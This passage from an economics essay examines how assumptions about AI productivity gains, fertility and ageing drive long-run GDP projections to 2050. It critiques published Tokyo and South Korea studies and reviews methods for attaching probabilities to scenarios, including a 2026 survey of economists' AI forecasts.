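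The standard indices also require the inputs to be independent, and in a projection of AI and the economy they may not be. If AI mainly replaces the growth that older technologies used to provide, as Jones's explanation of the steady 2% trend suggests, large gains from AI would go with small gains from everything else. At medium fertility, the grid would then shrink to three results, all between 123 and 126. But a strong economy could just as easily invest more in AI, so that both gains are small together or large together. The three results would then be 99, 123 and 157. The ranges for AI and for other productivity are the same in both cases, so the correlation between assumptions can matter as much as their ranges, and a plain grid leaves it out.

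### GDP per person reverses the order

So far high fertility has looked slightly better than low fertility because it gives a larger workforce and GDP, but many readers care more about income per person. Suppose the total population in 2050 is 87, 92 or 97 (2026 = 100) under low, medium and high fertility. These gaps are five times as wide as those in the workforce, because the total includes all the extra children.

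| | Low fertility | Medium fertility | High fertility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce | 85 | 86 | 87 |
| Population | 87 | 92 | 97 |
| GDP, middle levels of AI and other productivity | 122 | 123 | 125 |
| GDP per person | 140 | 134 | 129 |

The effect of fertility has changed sign, so low fertility now gives the highest figure, 9% above high fertility. Fertility's share of the variance rises from 0.5% to about 6.5%, still far below the shares of AI (42%) and other productivity (52%).

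This is a problem for any set of scenarios whose "optimistic" case combines high fertility, fast AI and a strong economy. In the grid, that combination has the highest GDP, 159, but its GDP per person is 163, compared with 178 for the same AI and productivity with low fertility. The label "optimistic" fits the concerns of a finance minister looking at debt relative to the economy, or a defence ministry looking at total resources, but it doesn't fit a household's standard of living in 2050.

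Low fertility is not plainly the optimistic case either, because the projection ends just before most of the extra children born under higher fertility would start work. Labelling the levels "high" and "low", and stating the measure by which any level is judged good or bad, could avoid the problem.

### The ranges decide the ranking

The 45% for AI depends on the ranges in the grid, so it is not a fact about AI alone. The table shows the decomposition of GDP repeated with one thing changed each time.

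| Change to the grid | Fertility | AI | Other productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 45% | 55% |
| AI adds up to 1.5 points a year, not 1.0 | 0.3% | 67% | 32% |
| Other productivity adds 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 points | 1% | 83% | 16% |
| AI's gain lasts 10 years, not 24 | 0.8% | 12% | 87% |
| The projection ends in 2070, and fertility changes the workforce by 11% either way | 12% | 39% | 48% |

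AI will account for most of the uncertainty in a projection if its author believes that ordinary productivity growth is predictable, and for very little if the author believes that AI's gains will be over in a decade. Neither result is wrong, but both mostly reflect what the author believed at the start, so the useful part of the analysis is the reason given for each range. A range for productivity based on decades of national data deserves more confidence than a range for AI based on a few studies that share inputs.

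Fertility is the exception, at least up to 2050. It accounts for at most 1% of the variance in the first four rows because it barely affects the workforce, whatever the other ranges are. Doubling its effect in the original grid, which gives workforce values of 84, 86 and 88, would raise its share only to about 2%. The ranking changes in the last row because by 2070 the extra children are old enough to work.

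### Choosing a different model

The fourth row of that table changed the formula and not a range. This kind of change can move the result more than any input, and a grid built on one formula will never show it. Here are four versions of the middle scenario:

| Model | GDP in 2050 |
|---|---|
| Gains from AI last all 24 years | 123 |
| Gains from AI last only the first 10 years | 115 |
| Automation makes up for the whole loss of workers | 143 |
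| Gains as in the first row until 2040, then GDP growth of 18% a year as machines take over all tasks | 590 |

The third row follows the finding of Acemoglu and colleagues that low birth rates have had no measurable effect on total GDP. This assumption raises GDP by 16%, about seven times the difference between high and low fertility. The last row uses the growth rate from Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, which makes GDP nearly five times that of the first row. By comparison, the highest result in the grid is only 62% above the lowest.

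Published work shows similar effects on a smaller scale. According to Brookings, the CBO finds that an extra 0.5 percentage points of yearly TFP growth over 30 years would lower US debt in 2055 by 43 percentage points of GDP. An interest rate that rises a little further above the baseline each year would raise it by 48 points. But if each dollar of public debt displaced 66 cents of private investment instead of the usual assumption of 33 cents, debt would be more than 94 points higher. The displacement rate is an assumption about how the economy works rather than part of a scenario, and most readers of the projections never see it.

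In the survey by Liu and McKibbin, the highest model projection of US GDP per person in 2050 is more than a third above the lowest, a wider gap than any single assumption produces in the 27-scenario grid. Some of the gap comes from different inputs and some from different equations, and readers can seldom separate the two from the published results.

Analysts can include the choice of model in the decomposition as another input. If the 27 scenarios have a combined probability of 99% and the version with 18% growth after 2040 has the other 1%, the choice between the two models accounts for about 58% of the variance in log GDP, more than fertility, AI and other productivity together. If the fast-growth version has a probability of 5%, the choice accounts for about 87%. Unless forecasters can rule out fast growth almost completely, narrowing the range for AI from 0.9 points to 0.5 would address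 the smaller part of the uncertainty.

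## Two published projections examined: Tokyo and South Korea

Two studies from 2025 each weigh the effects of AI against those of ageing in one economy up to 2050, using different methods. For Tokyo, an economist trained a machine-learning model on two decades of data and ran it on a grid of 27 scenarios. For South Korea, economists at the IMF and the Bank of Korea calculated the loss from ageing and the gain from AI separately, then multiplied the two.

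### The Tokyo grid

Kikuchi (2025), in *AI-Driven Spatial Distribution Dynamics*, mainly asks whether AI pulls economic activity towards Tokyo's central wards or lets it spread out. The study covers the 23 special wards at the core of Tokyo from 2000 to 2023 and six industries: information and communications, finance, professional services, manufacturing, retail and health care. It has 3,312 observations, one for each ward, industry and year. Kikuchi measures AI adoption by combining patents, job advertisements, government surveys and investment data.

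Kikuchi blends four methods to project the wards forward. Random forests and gradient boosting each combine many decision trees, ARIMA extends a series from its own past, and the fourth method is a neural network. The blend has an R² of 0.89 for employment, 0.83 for industry concentration and 0.76 for productivity, where 1 would mean exact predictions.

The 27 scenarios combine three levels each of demography, AI adoption and the economy:

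| Level | Demography | AI adoption | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Fertility 1.1, immigration 0.1% a year | 2% a year, 3% productivity boost | "Crisis": 25% chance of a shock, 50% intensity, 0.5% growth |
| Middle | Fertility 1.3, immigration 0.2% a year | 5% a year, 8% productivity boost | "Volatile": 15% chance, 30% intensity, 1.5% growth |
| High | Fertility 1.6, immigration 0.5% a year | 10% a year, 15% productivity boost | "Stable": 5% chance, 10% intensity, 2% growth |

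Kikuchi publishes results for three of the 27 combinations. The figures are for 2050, with 2023 as 100:

| Demography, AI, economy | Productivity | Employment | Concentration in central wards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low, crisis | 82.1 | 78.5 | 75.2 |
| Middle, middle, stable | 108.3 | 96.2 | 95.8 |
| High, high, stable | 142.7 | 112.4 | 118.6 |

Productivity therefore ends between 18% lower and 43% higher than in 2023, and concentration between 25% lower and 19% higher. Kikuchi concludes that aggressive AI adoption can offset 60 to 80% of the productivity decline that ageing causes. The other 24 results are missing, and no scenario has a probability.

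The paper also doesn't explain how the numbers in the first table produce those in the second. The crisis economy has a 25% chance each year of a 50% loss, so its expected loss is 12.5% a year. If those losses were permanent, about 3% of output would be left by 2050. If the economy recovered fully from every shock, growth of 0.5% a year would make output 14% larger by then. In the bottom case, productivity multiplied by employment is 64, which matches neither result. The middle case is just as puzzling, because productivity grows by only 0.3% a year although the base growth rate is 2%.

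### What a good fit on past data shows

An R² of 0.89 is less impressive than it seems, because the model's inputs include the same outcomes from one, two and three years earlier. Employment changes little from year to year within a ward but varies widely between wards. If the spread between wards and industries were ten times a typical yearly change, a rule that repeats last year's figure would have an R² of 1 − (1/10)² = 0.99. Kikuchi also reports average errors and tests the model on years it was not trained on, but doesn't compare it with such a rule.

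The test also covers a shorter period than the projection. The data span only 23 years, from 2000 to 2023, so a model can't learn directly from them how conditions in one year affect outcomes 27 years later. It has to reach 2050 by repeatedly treating its own predictions as data and predicting again. A bias of half a percent a year would barely show in the reported fit but would grow to 14% over 27 yearly steps.

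A deeper problem is that the scenarios assume AI levels beyond the range of the data. Adoption in 2019 averaged 17.8% across the six industries, from 5.7% in retail to 34.7% in information and communications. If adoption rose five percentage points a year, every industry would reach 100% well before 2050. A random forest predicts by averaging past cases that resemble the new one, so if the highest adoption in its training data is 60%, it gives the same forecast for 100% as for 60%. The ARIMA part uses only past values of the series it predicts, so its forecast is the same in every AI scenario. A neural network can produce a forecast for any level of adoption, but no data constrain its forecasts for levels beyond those in its training data.

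Adding more wards would not help much, because all 23 went through the same recessions. The 3,312 observations cover only 24 years of the national economy, and ChatGPT existed for just over one of them.

### Does the Tokyo range measure AI policy?

Kikuchi writes that the range of outcomes "underscores the critical importance of strategic AI policy design". The published results can't support that claim, because no two of the three cases differ only in AI. From the bottom case to the top, demography, AI and the economy all improve. The middle and top cases share a stable economy, which makes them a better comparison, but fertility and immigration still change along with AI.

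The scenario levels allow a rough estimate of AI's contribution. If adoption starts from zero and rises by two percentage points a year, it reaches 54% by 2050, and a 3% boost then adds about 1.6% to productivity. Aggressive adoption is complete by 2050 and adds 15%. On this reading, AI makes productivity 13% higher in the top case than in the bottom one, but the published gap is 74%. Between the middle and top cases, AI makes productivity about 6% higher, while the published gap is 32%. The model also includes AI's interaction with digital infrastructure and workers' skills, so the full effect could be larger. Two more rows of results, identical except for AI, would be enough to show the full effect.

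The paper attributes to AI some of the effect of immigration. Immigration is part of the demographic level, and a rate of 0.5% a year instead of 0.1% would make the population about 11% larger after 27 years. Unlike newborn children, most migrants would join the workforce on arrival.

The claim that AI offsets 60 to 80% of ageing's effect has the same gap. The paper doesn't include the two numbers needed to check it, which are productivity in 2050 with ageing and little AI, and productivity in 2050 with ageing and a lot of AI, all else equal.

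The 15% boost is also far above what Japanese firms have gained so far. *AI Investment and Firm Productivity* (2025), a study of Japanese companies, estimates that investing in AI raises TFP by 2.4 percentage points, close to Kikuchi's conservative 3%. Even that may be too high. To separate AI's effect from other differences between firms, the study uses the characteristics of their executives, since 47% of chief executives under 45 adopt AI and only 12% of those over 65 do. This method works only if young executives don't raise productivity in other ways, which seems unlikely. On the other hand, AI is now much better than the systems those firms bought, and Goldman Sachs assumed in 2023 that output per worker would rise 15% once AI had spread widely. The 15% boost is a reasonable upper scenario, but the Tokyo data don't support it.

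Kikuchi's estimates of what AI has already done in Tokyo come from observed data, so they should be more reliable than the rest of the paper. Five statistical methods find that AI raised the concentration of industries by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points, with the effect levelling off after two or three years. The breakdown by industry is harder to trust. Kikuchi finds an effect of 8.4 points in industries that are ready for AI and 1.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in those that are not. But the second group includes hospitality and transport, which are not among the six industries in the data. The first group's three industries should give 3 × 23 × 24 = 1,656 observations, yet the table lists 1,104. It would be sensible to ask for the data before using these estimates.

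### South Korea: 0.835 × 1.126

Chang and colleagues project that ageing alone will lower South Korea's output by 16.5% between 2023 and 2050. They estimate AI's effect with a model that splits work into tasks, some of which AI takes over. AI displaces some workers in all three of their scenarios.

| Scenario | What else AI does | Gain in TFP | Gain in output | Output in 2050 after ageing (2023 = 100) |
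|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes some workers more valuable | 1.1% | 8.4% | 90.5 |
| 2 | Raises productivity in all jobs | 2.1% | 4.2% | 87.0 |
| 3 | Both | 3.2% | 12.6% | 94.0 |

The last column multiplies the two effects. For the third scenario, 0.835 × 1.126 = 0.940, a fall of 6.0%. Asia Business Daily's *AI Adoption, Which Jobs Become 'Winners'?* reports the published figure as 5.9%, and the difference is due to rounding.

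The output gains in the first two scenarios, 8.4% and 4.2%, add up to exactly the 12.6% in the third, and the TFP gains add up in the same way. Any effect of displacement would appear in both of the first two scenarios and be counted twice in the sum, so the totals match only if displacement adds nothing. Yet *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga et al., 2024), the IMF staff note that describes the model, finds that output in Britain rises by almost 10% even when AI does little except displace workers. A likelier explanation is that 4.2% is the extra gain from adding the productivity effect to the first scenario. The economist Jong-Wha Lee splits the 12.6% this way in a seminar talk, with 8.4% from complementarity and 4.2% from productivity (Lee, 2026). If so, the low end of the range is 8.4%, and the seemingly pessimistic 4.2% scenario is only one component of the optimistic one.

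### What the Korean calculation holds still

The paper gives enough detail to work backwards from the 16.5%. It sets labour's share of income at 0.517, so if only labour changes, output changes in proportion to labour input raised to the power 0.517:

**0.835 = L^0.517, so L = 0.835^(1 ÷ 0.517) ≈ 0.71**

Labour input therefore falls by about 29%, or 1.3% a year. This is plausible, since Lee has the working-age population falling by 1.4% a year over the same period. The calculation also includes a shift from younger full-time workers to older part-time ones.

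Chang and colleagues hold everything else constant. They keep labour force participation at today's level for each age and sex, and they assume no growth in capital or productivity apart from AI. The next table shows the effect of changing one of these assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Output in 2050, ageing alone | Output in 2050 with AI's 12.6% |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 83.5 | 94.0 |
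| Higher participation adds 10% to labour input | 87.7 | 98.8 |
| Labour's share is two thirds | 79.3 | 89.2 |
| Capital shrinks in step with output | 70.6 | 79.4 |
| Other productivity grows 0.74% a year | 101.9 | 114.7 |
| Other productivity grows 1% a year | 109.2 | 123.0 |

Participation is likely to rise, as Lee expects for women and older workers, but capital matters more. With the capital stock frozen and 29% less labour, each remaining unit of labour has about 42% more equipment, so output falls by less than 29%. If firms instead let capital shrink until its ratio to output returned to the old level, output would fall by the full 29%. Korea's capital has been growing, however, and from 2010 to 2019 that growth contributed 1.8 of the 3.3 percentage points of yearly GDP growth in Lee's figures.

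TFP contributed 0.74 points a year in that decade. If it kept growing at that rate for 27 years, it would cancel the whole loss from ageing without any gain from AI. At 1% a year, the 16.5% fall becomes a 9% rise. Because productivity growth includes whatever AI adds, the last two rows in the right-hand column may count some of that gain twice.

This is why the 16.5% and the 5.9% are poor guides to the size of the Korean economy in 2050. The Bank of Korea itself puts potential growth at about 2% a year now and projects that it will fall to the low to middle 1% range in the 2030s and to between 0 and 1% in the 2040s, according to Asia Business Daily's *Potential Growth Rate Expected to Plunge to Low to Mid 1% Range*. If growth averaged 2%, 1.3% and 0.5% in those periods, for example, the economy would be about 35% larger in 2050 than in 2023. In the OECD projection that Lee cites, growth stays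 positive until 2058. The bank has published both a 5.9% fall and growth rates that imply a rise of about a third. The two are compatible because the 5.9% figure leaves out most of what makes economies grow, so it is not a forecast of GDP.

### An AI gain with no date

The ageing loss runs from 2023 to 2050, but the 12.6% gain from AI has no dates. The model of Cazzaniga and colleagues assumes that firms adopt AI to its full potential, then compares the economy before adoption with its state once it has settled. In their British version, most of the gain comes within ten years of adoption, but the model doesn't determine when adoption happens.

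If the Korean gain started in 2025 and arrived at a steady pace until 2065, it would reach about 7.7% by 2050, and output would be 10% below its 2023 level instead of 6%. The Bank of Korea expects the trend number of people in work to start falling in 2032, according to Asia Business Daily's *Trend Number of Employed Persons to Decline from 2032*. If the whole gain arrived by 2035, Korea would therefore get most of the benefit from AI before most of the loss from ageing. Growth in the 2040s would then be weaker than the average over the whole period suggests, which would matter to a finance ministry.

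Other models do give a date. A column from RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, reports that in a scenario of high productivity growth, AI raises US output by 5.4% after ten years and output in Europe and Japan by nearly as much. The US gain is less than half the largest Korean gain.

Cazzaniga and colleagues assume that AI will reduce labour's share of British income by 5.5 percentage points because the share fell by that much between 1980 and 2014, when firms automated routine work. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, the full paper on the model, apply the same change to the years 2014 to 2048. They chose it to compare AI with earlier automation on equal terms and don't present it as a forecast.

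In the basic version of the model, AI raises British output by 10.6%. When firms can decide how much AI to adopt, the gain almost doubles, to 20.7%, because AI can do the work of highly paid people and firms save more by using it. If letting firms decide also doubled the Korean gain, Korean output in 2050 would be about 4% above its 2023 level, even with ageing and no other growth. This modelling choice affects projected output more than the choice among the three published scenarios.

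The two halves of the Korean calculation also contradict each other. The ageing half holds capital constant, but in the AI half firms invest heavily, which is why a 3.2% gain in TFP becomes a 12.6% gain in output. The ageing half also holds labour's share constant, but if the Korean version of the model follows the British one, the AI half lowers that share by 5.5 points, to 0.462. A shortage of workers reduces output less when labour's share is smaller, so ageing would reduce output by 15% and the combined fall would be about 4%. The correction is small, but it shows that the losses and gains are not independent, although multiplying them assumes they are.

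### What Korean firms had gained by 2022

Chang and colleagues also tested whether AI had raised productivity in Korean firms, using the official Survey of Business Activities from 2017 to 2022. Their baseline regression compared firms that used AI with firms that didn't, controlling for size, age, industry, year and the firm's result a year earlier. AI had no significant effect on productivity, measured as revenue per employee, though firms using AI were more profitable. When the researchers let the effect differ between firms, they found productivity gains only among larger and older firms.

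This is weak evidence against the 12.6%, because only 4.3% of the firms used AI in 2022 and nearly all of the data come from before ChatGPT. But it doesn't support the scenarios either, and the paper's main result depends on a gain in output that its firm data do not yet show.

The bank's June 2026 study of generative AI, discussed earlier, found that workers saved time but had not turned it into output. The bank's note, *AI 도입은 생산성을 높이는가?* (Does adopting AI raise productivity?), treats the potential gain of 1.0 percentage point as an upper bound, in a period when GDP grew by 3.9%, the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. At that pace of AI gains, a 12.6% gain would take about 30 years. Better AI could shorten that considerably, but Korean firms would first have to start using the time they save.

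### What a planner could do with each study

A Tokyo planner deciding where to lay fibre-optic cable or permit offices needs detail about wards and industries. The Korean study has no such detail, but Kikuchi's design could provide it. Kikuchi's design could also pick up links between ageing and AI, such as firms automating because they can't find staff, which the Korean calculation excludes. But the planner can't see how the model reached its results or which assumption produced them, so they can't tell what a different immigration policy would do. With all 27 results for each ward, the planner could at least compare scenarios that differ in one respect. For now, the estimates of AI's past effects are more useful than the indices for 2050, provided that the data behind them hold up.

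The Korean design is crude, but a ministry official can rebuild it on a calculator and replace any number in it. It answers the narrower question of how large AI's gain would have to be to make up for missing workers. On the published assumptions, that gain is about 20% by 2050 (1 ÷ 0.835 ≈ 1.20), and a 12.6% gain would cover roughly two thirds of it. Of the numbers in the two studies, planners can use the 29% fall in labour input with most confidence, because it depends mostly on people already alive. Much higher immigration or later retirement would still change it, and those are decisions for the same ministries.

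## How probabilities are attached to long-run outcomes

Kikuchi's scenarios for Tokyo have no probabilities, so a planner can't tell whether the worst one has a one-in-three or a one-in-a-thousand chance. Climate researchers and demographers have argued for decades about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios.

### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios and deliberately assigned them no probabilities. Its projections of warming by 2100 based on these scenarios ranged from 1.4 to 5.8°C. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers couldn't decide how much to spend on avoiding 5.8°C without some idea of how likely it was. He argued that if experts declined to estimate this, less informed people would.

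Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated measurements, but the 21st century cannot be repeated. Births, technology and politics also depend on one another and on choices people have yet to make, so in their view any probability would only be someone's opinion.

A probability attached to a long-run outcome is an opinion, but people often act on opinions about unrepeatable events, and some are much better informed than others. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, is a harder problem because one outcome in 2050 can't show whether a stated 10% was right.

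The grid of 27 scenarios for GDP in 2050 illustrates Schneider's warning about users. Nine of the results are above 130, so a reader will naturally take the chance of passing 130 to be about a third. If the author adds a fourth level for AI, 1.5 points a year, the grid gains nine scenarios, all above 130. The apparent chance then rises to 18 in 36, or a half, even though the author has learned nothing new about AI. Readers therefore use probabilities even when the author leaves them out, and those probabilities depend on how many scenarios the author happened to include.

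Demographers had a similar argument about high and low variants, which, according to *Dimensions of global population projections*, a 2010 review, are supposed to cover a "plausible range". Ronald Lee, a demographer at the University of California, Berkeley, criticised the way official agencies bundled assumptions in these variants. Many combined high births with long lives in the high variant, because both make the population larger, and low births with short lives in the low one. This can produce a wide range for total population and almost none for the figure that pension planners need. Suppose a country expects 50 people over 65 for every 100 workers:

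| | Over 65 | Workers | Over 65 per 100 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High variant: more births, longer lives | 55 | 110 | 50 |
| Low variant: fewer births, shorter lives | 45 | 90 | 50 |
| Fewer births, longer lives | 55 | 90 | 61 |
| More births, shorter lives | 45 | 110 | 41 |

The two official variants give the same ratio, as if it were certain. The UN's variants change only births, so they avoid this fault, but its simulated paths address Lee's objection better because they let births and deaths vary separately.

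### Extending the past

Probabilities for future growth can be estimated from how much growth has varied in the past. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, use data on GDP per person in 113 countries, from as early as 1900. They filter out movements shorter than about 15 years, such as recessions, then split each country's income into a worldwide trend and the country's own gap from that trend, which fades over decades or centuries.

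The trend's growth rate follows the same kind of rule that the UN uses for fertility in low-fertility countries, drifting up or down for long periods and slowly returning to an average, estimated at 1.9% a year. A computer simulates many futures from these rules, and the spread of the results gives the probabilities. The table shows ranges that should contain the outcome two times out of three.

| | Average growth per person, 67% range | Income per person at the end (2017 = 1) |
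|---|---|---|
| United States, next 50 years | 0.6% to 2.7% | 1.3 to 3.8 |
| United States, next 100 years | 0.7% to 2.6% | 2.0 to 13 |
| World, next 100 years | 1.1% to 3.0% | 3.0 to 19 |

The range for average growth is slightly narrower over 100 years than over 50, because good and bad decades partly cancel out. The range for income still widens, since a small difference in growth compounds for twice as long.

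When the three economists forecast each country from its own history alone, the median forecast was that South Koreans would be more than six times as rich as Americans a century from now. The joint model, which pools the countries, avoids this because it assumes that they all eventually approach a common path.

The width of these ranges depends partly on judgement, mainly about how far the trend growth rate can drift over the long run. A record of little more than a century contains few such swings, so the economists had to assume a range of plausible values, which the data barely changed. Allowing for larger swings widens the forecast ranges and lowers the median. They also estimated the model on data up to 1977 and compared its predictions with what followed. The predictions were too optimistic, with about half the countries ending up in the bottom quarter of the range predicted for their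 position relative to the trend. Versions that started in 1987 and 1997 did reasonably well.

The data end in 2017, so they contain no effect of generative AI. The model can produce a few unusually good decades, but the data it was estimated on include nothing like a switch to growth of 18% a year. Its probabilities are conditional on the future resembling the past century, which is the main point in dispute about AI.

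### Asking experts for ranges

Experts can allow for things that have never happened when they estimate probabilities. In *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (2018), Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus asked specialists in economic growth for a best guess and a range of possible growth rates, and compared the answers with a statistical forecast. Their main result was a median growth rate of 2.1% a year for world GDP per person from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, growth has an 80% chance of being between 0.7% and 3.5% a year. After 90 years, the world would be about twice as rich at the lower rate and about 22 times as rich at the higher rate. The economists concluded that existing forecasts greatly understated the uncertainty.

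Even this range may be too narrow. *Stochastic population forecasts based on conditional expert opinions*, a 2012 paper, describes experts' well-known tendency to underestimate uncertainty, particularly when recent trends have been stable. Asking more experts is not enough to correct this, because people who read the same papers tend to miss the same things.

The result also depends on how the researcher combines the experts' answers. Suppose one expert is sure that growth will be between 1% and 2%, and another is sure that it will be between 4% and 5%. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 2.5% to 3.5%, which both experts consider impossible. Pooling their probabilities gives a range of 1% to 5%, with no probability between 2% and 4%. Averaging often produces more accurate forecasts when experts' errors cancel, but it hides how much they disagree.

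### Combining the two

Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, needed economic growth and population paths to 2300 to estimate the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide. That estimate is an average over all possible futures, so it can't be calculated from scenarios that have no probabilities attached. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, describe how the projections combine statistics with judgement. The team extended the UN's probabilistic population model by two centuries and revised it after nine demographers reviewed the results. For economic growth, the team reweighted the simulated paths from the model of Müller and colleagues to fit a survey of experts.

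Suppose 10% of the simulated paths have growth above 3% a year, but the experts put the chance at 5%. Each of those paths then counts half as much, and every other path counts about 6% more. This keeps the realistic ups and downs of the simulated paths while letting experts correct the odds.

In the median path, world population peaks at 11 billion around 2130 and falls to 7.3 billion in 2300, with a 90% range of 2.8 to 21 billion. Growth in GDP per person averages 0.88% a year to 2300, with a 90% range of 0.17% to 2.7%. Over 280 years, the lower rate would make people 1.6 times as rich as in 2020, the median about 12 times and the upper rate about 1,700 times. The most extreme paths went beyond these ranges, and the appendix to *The Social Cost of Carbon*, an earlier paper on the projections, describes how the team censored them.

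Rennert and colleagues acknowledge that scenarios are good for exploring futures well outside historical experience. Their own method is weaker there because reweighting changes how much each simulated path counts but adds no new paths. If the statistical model never produces an economy that machines run by themselves, the reweighted projections won't include one either, even if an expert thinks it has a 10% chance.

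### What 560 people expected from AI

The most detailed survey of AI's economic effects is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, it collected forecasts for the US economy from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average.

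The researchers described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030 and asked respondents how likely each was. They told respondents to count an ability only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, whether or not firms had adopted it.

| AI progress | What AI can do by the end of 2030 | Average probability, economists |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Does half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | 38.6% |
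| Moderate | Does almost all five-day freelance software jobs, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does years of research in months or days | 14.0% |

Respondents then forecast the economy four times, once taking everything into account and once for each level of AI progress. The table gives each group's median answer overall and under rapid progress, with the typical 80% range in brackets. Growth is the yearly average for 2045 to 2049, and participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

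| | Growth, overall | Growth, rapid AI | Participation in 2050, overall | Participation in 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0) | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3 to 9.3) | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0 to 7.0) | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5 to 7.1) | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The economists' 2.5% is well above the 1.3% and 1.6% that the official long-run projections in the comparison give for the late 2040s. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, compares their participation forecast of 58.3% with the Congressional Budget Office's much higher projection of about 62.2%, which is close to today's rate. Under rapid progress, GDP in 2050 would be $54.7 trillion, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion in the overall forecast.

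The researchers estimate that AI causes about 60% of the fall in participation under rapid progress. They compare the 55.0% participation rate that economists expect in that scenario with the 59.2% expected if AI progress is slow. The 4.2-point difference is about 11 million people in today's adult population, which the researchers round to 10 million.

The economists' forecasts are fairly consistent with each other. If AI progress is rapid, they expect output per hour to grow by 4.0% a year around 2050 and participation to fall by about 0.4% a year between 2030 and 2050. The US population is projected to grow by about 0.3% a year. Together, these figures imply GDP growth of 3.9% a year, close to the economists' forecast of 3.5%. For their overall forecast, the same sum gives 2.6%, compared with a GDP forecast of 2.5%.

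The economists expect surprisingly little economic growth from very capable AI. In the rapid scenario, machines outdo people at most things by 2030, yet growth 20 years later is only one percentage point higher than in the overall forecast. In their written reasons, the economists mainly cited the decades firms took to make good use of electricity and computers. They also mentioned ageing, trade conflicts and shortages of energy and chips.

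### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by pooling the economists' probabilities and decomposing the variance in their growth forecasts for 2030.

| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth, for a given level of AI | 78.7% |
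| Disagreement between economists about growth, for a given level of AI | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the level of AI | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the level of AI | 0.3% |

AI capability therefore accounts for about 5% of the total variance, but most of the total is each forecaster's own uncertainty rather than disagreement between forecasters. About 2% of the disagreement (0.3 out of 16.4) concerns AI's capabilities, and the other 98% concerns its economic effects. The forecasts for 2050 give nearly the same split.

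The result is evidence against Cunningham's claim as far as economists are concerned, but it depends heavily on how small they expect AI's effect to be. The decomposition has two cases, rapid progress and everything else. If rapid progress has probability *p*, the variance that comes from not knowing which case will happen is:

**p × (1 − p) × (difference in expected growth between the cases)²**

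With *p* at 14%, the published 5% share of variance implies a difference in expected growth of about one percentage point. If the economists had expected growth to be five points higher under rapid progress, with the same spread within each case, AI capability would account for about 59% of the variance. The researchers' worked example, in which two imaginary forecasters expect growth of 6% and 8% under rapid progress, gives 89%. An economist who believes that capable AI would transform growth therefore has good reason to care most about whether it arrives.

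Two features of the method may also reduce the share of disagreement attributed to AI. The researchers capped growth at 10% a year to keep a few extreme forecasts from dominating the variance, although some AI experts predicted far more. Forecasters who imagined "rapid" progress may have had different kinds of AI in mind, so some of the disagreement counted as economic may be about AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this second problem but think it is small, because the forecasters' written reasons describe similar kinds of AI.

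About 3% of the experts invited finished the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known names such as Nobel prize winners. Adjusting the economists' answers for experience and location had little effect, but such adjustments cannot show how the people who declined would have answered. The researchers also suspect that the historical data displayed next to each question kept respondents' forecasts too close to the past.

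Opinions about AI can also change quickly. A different panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February and early March 2026, and its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey (the 14% above is the mean). The panels differed in membership as well as timing, so the gap may not reflect a change in opinion. But AI agents now often finish day-long software jobs, which is already close to part of the slow scenario for 2030. The two panels' economic forecasts hardly differed.

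### Why the mean moves more than the median

Most of the figures in the survey are medians, which split the possible outcomes into two equally likely halves. The mean weights each outcome by its size as well as its probability, and for GDP in 2050 it can be far from the median.

Part of the gap comes from compounding. If average growth over *n* years has a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation *s*, then:

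**mean GDP ÷ median GDP ≈ e^((n × s)² ÷ 2)**

If annual growth has the standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points given by Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, mean GDP is about 3.5% above the median after 24 years and 63% above it after 90. The mean is higher because growth above the median rate raises GDP by more than growth equally far below it lowers GDP.

A fat tail (a small but real chance of an extreme outcome) has a much larger effect by 2050. The next table gives the 27 grid scenarios equal weight, then adds the earlier fast-growth scenario, which has a GDP of 590.

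| Probability of the fast-growth scenario | Median GDP in 2050 | Mean GDP in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 125 | 125 |
| 1% | 125 | 130 |
| 5% | 125 | 149 |
| 10% | 125 | 172 |
| 20% | 126 | 218 |

The median barely moves, even when the chance of fast growth is one in five. Two forecasters could therefore agree on a median of 125 while one expects ordinary growth and the other sees a serious chance of an economic transformation. The 10th and 90th percentiles matter because a survey that reports only medians would not show this difference, though even those percentiles would miss a 5% chance of fast growth.

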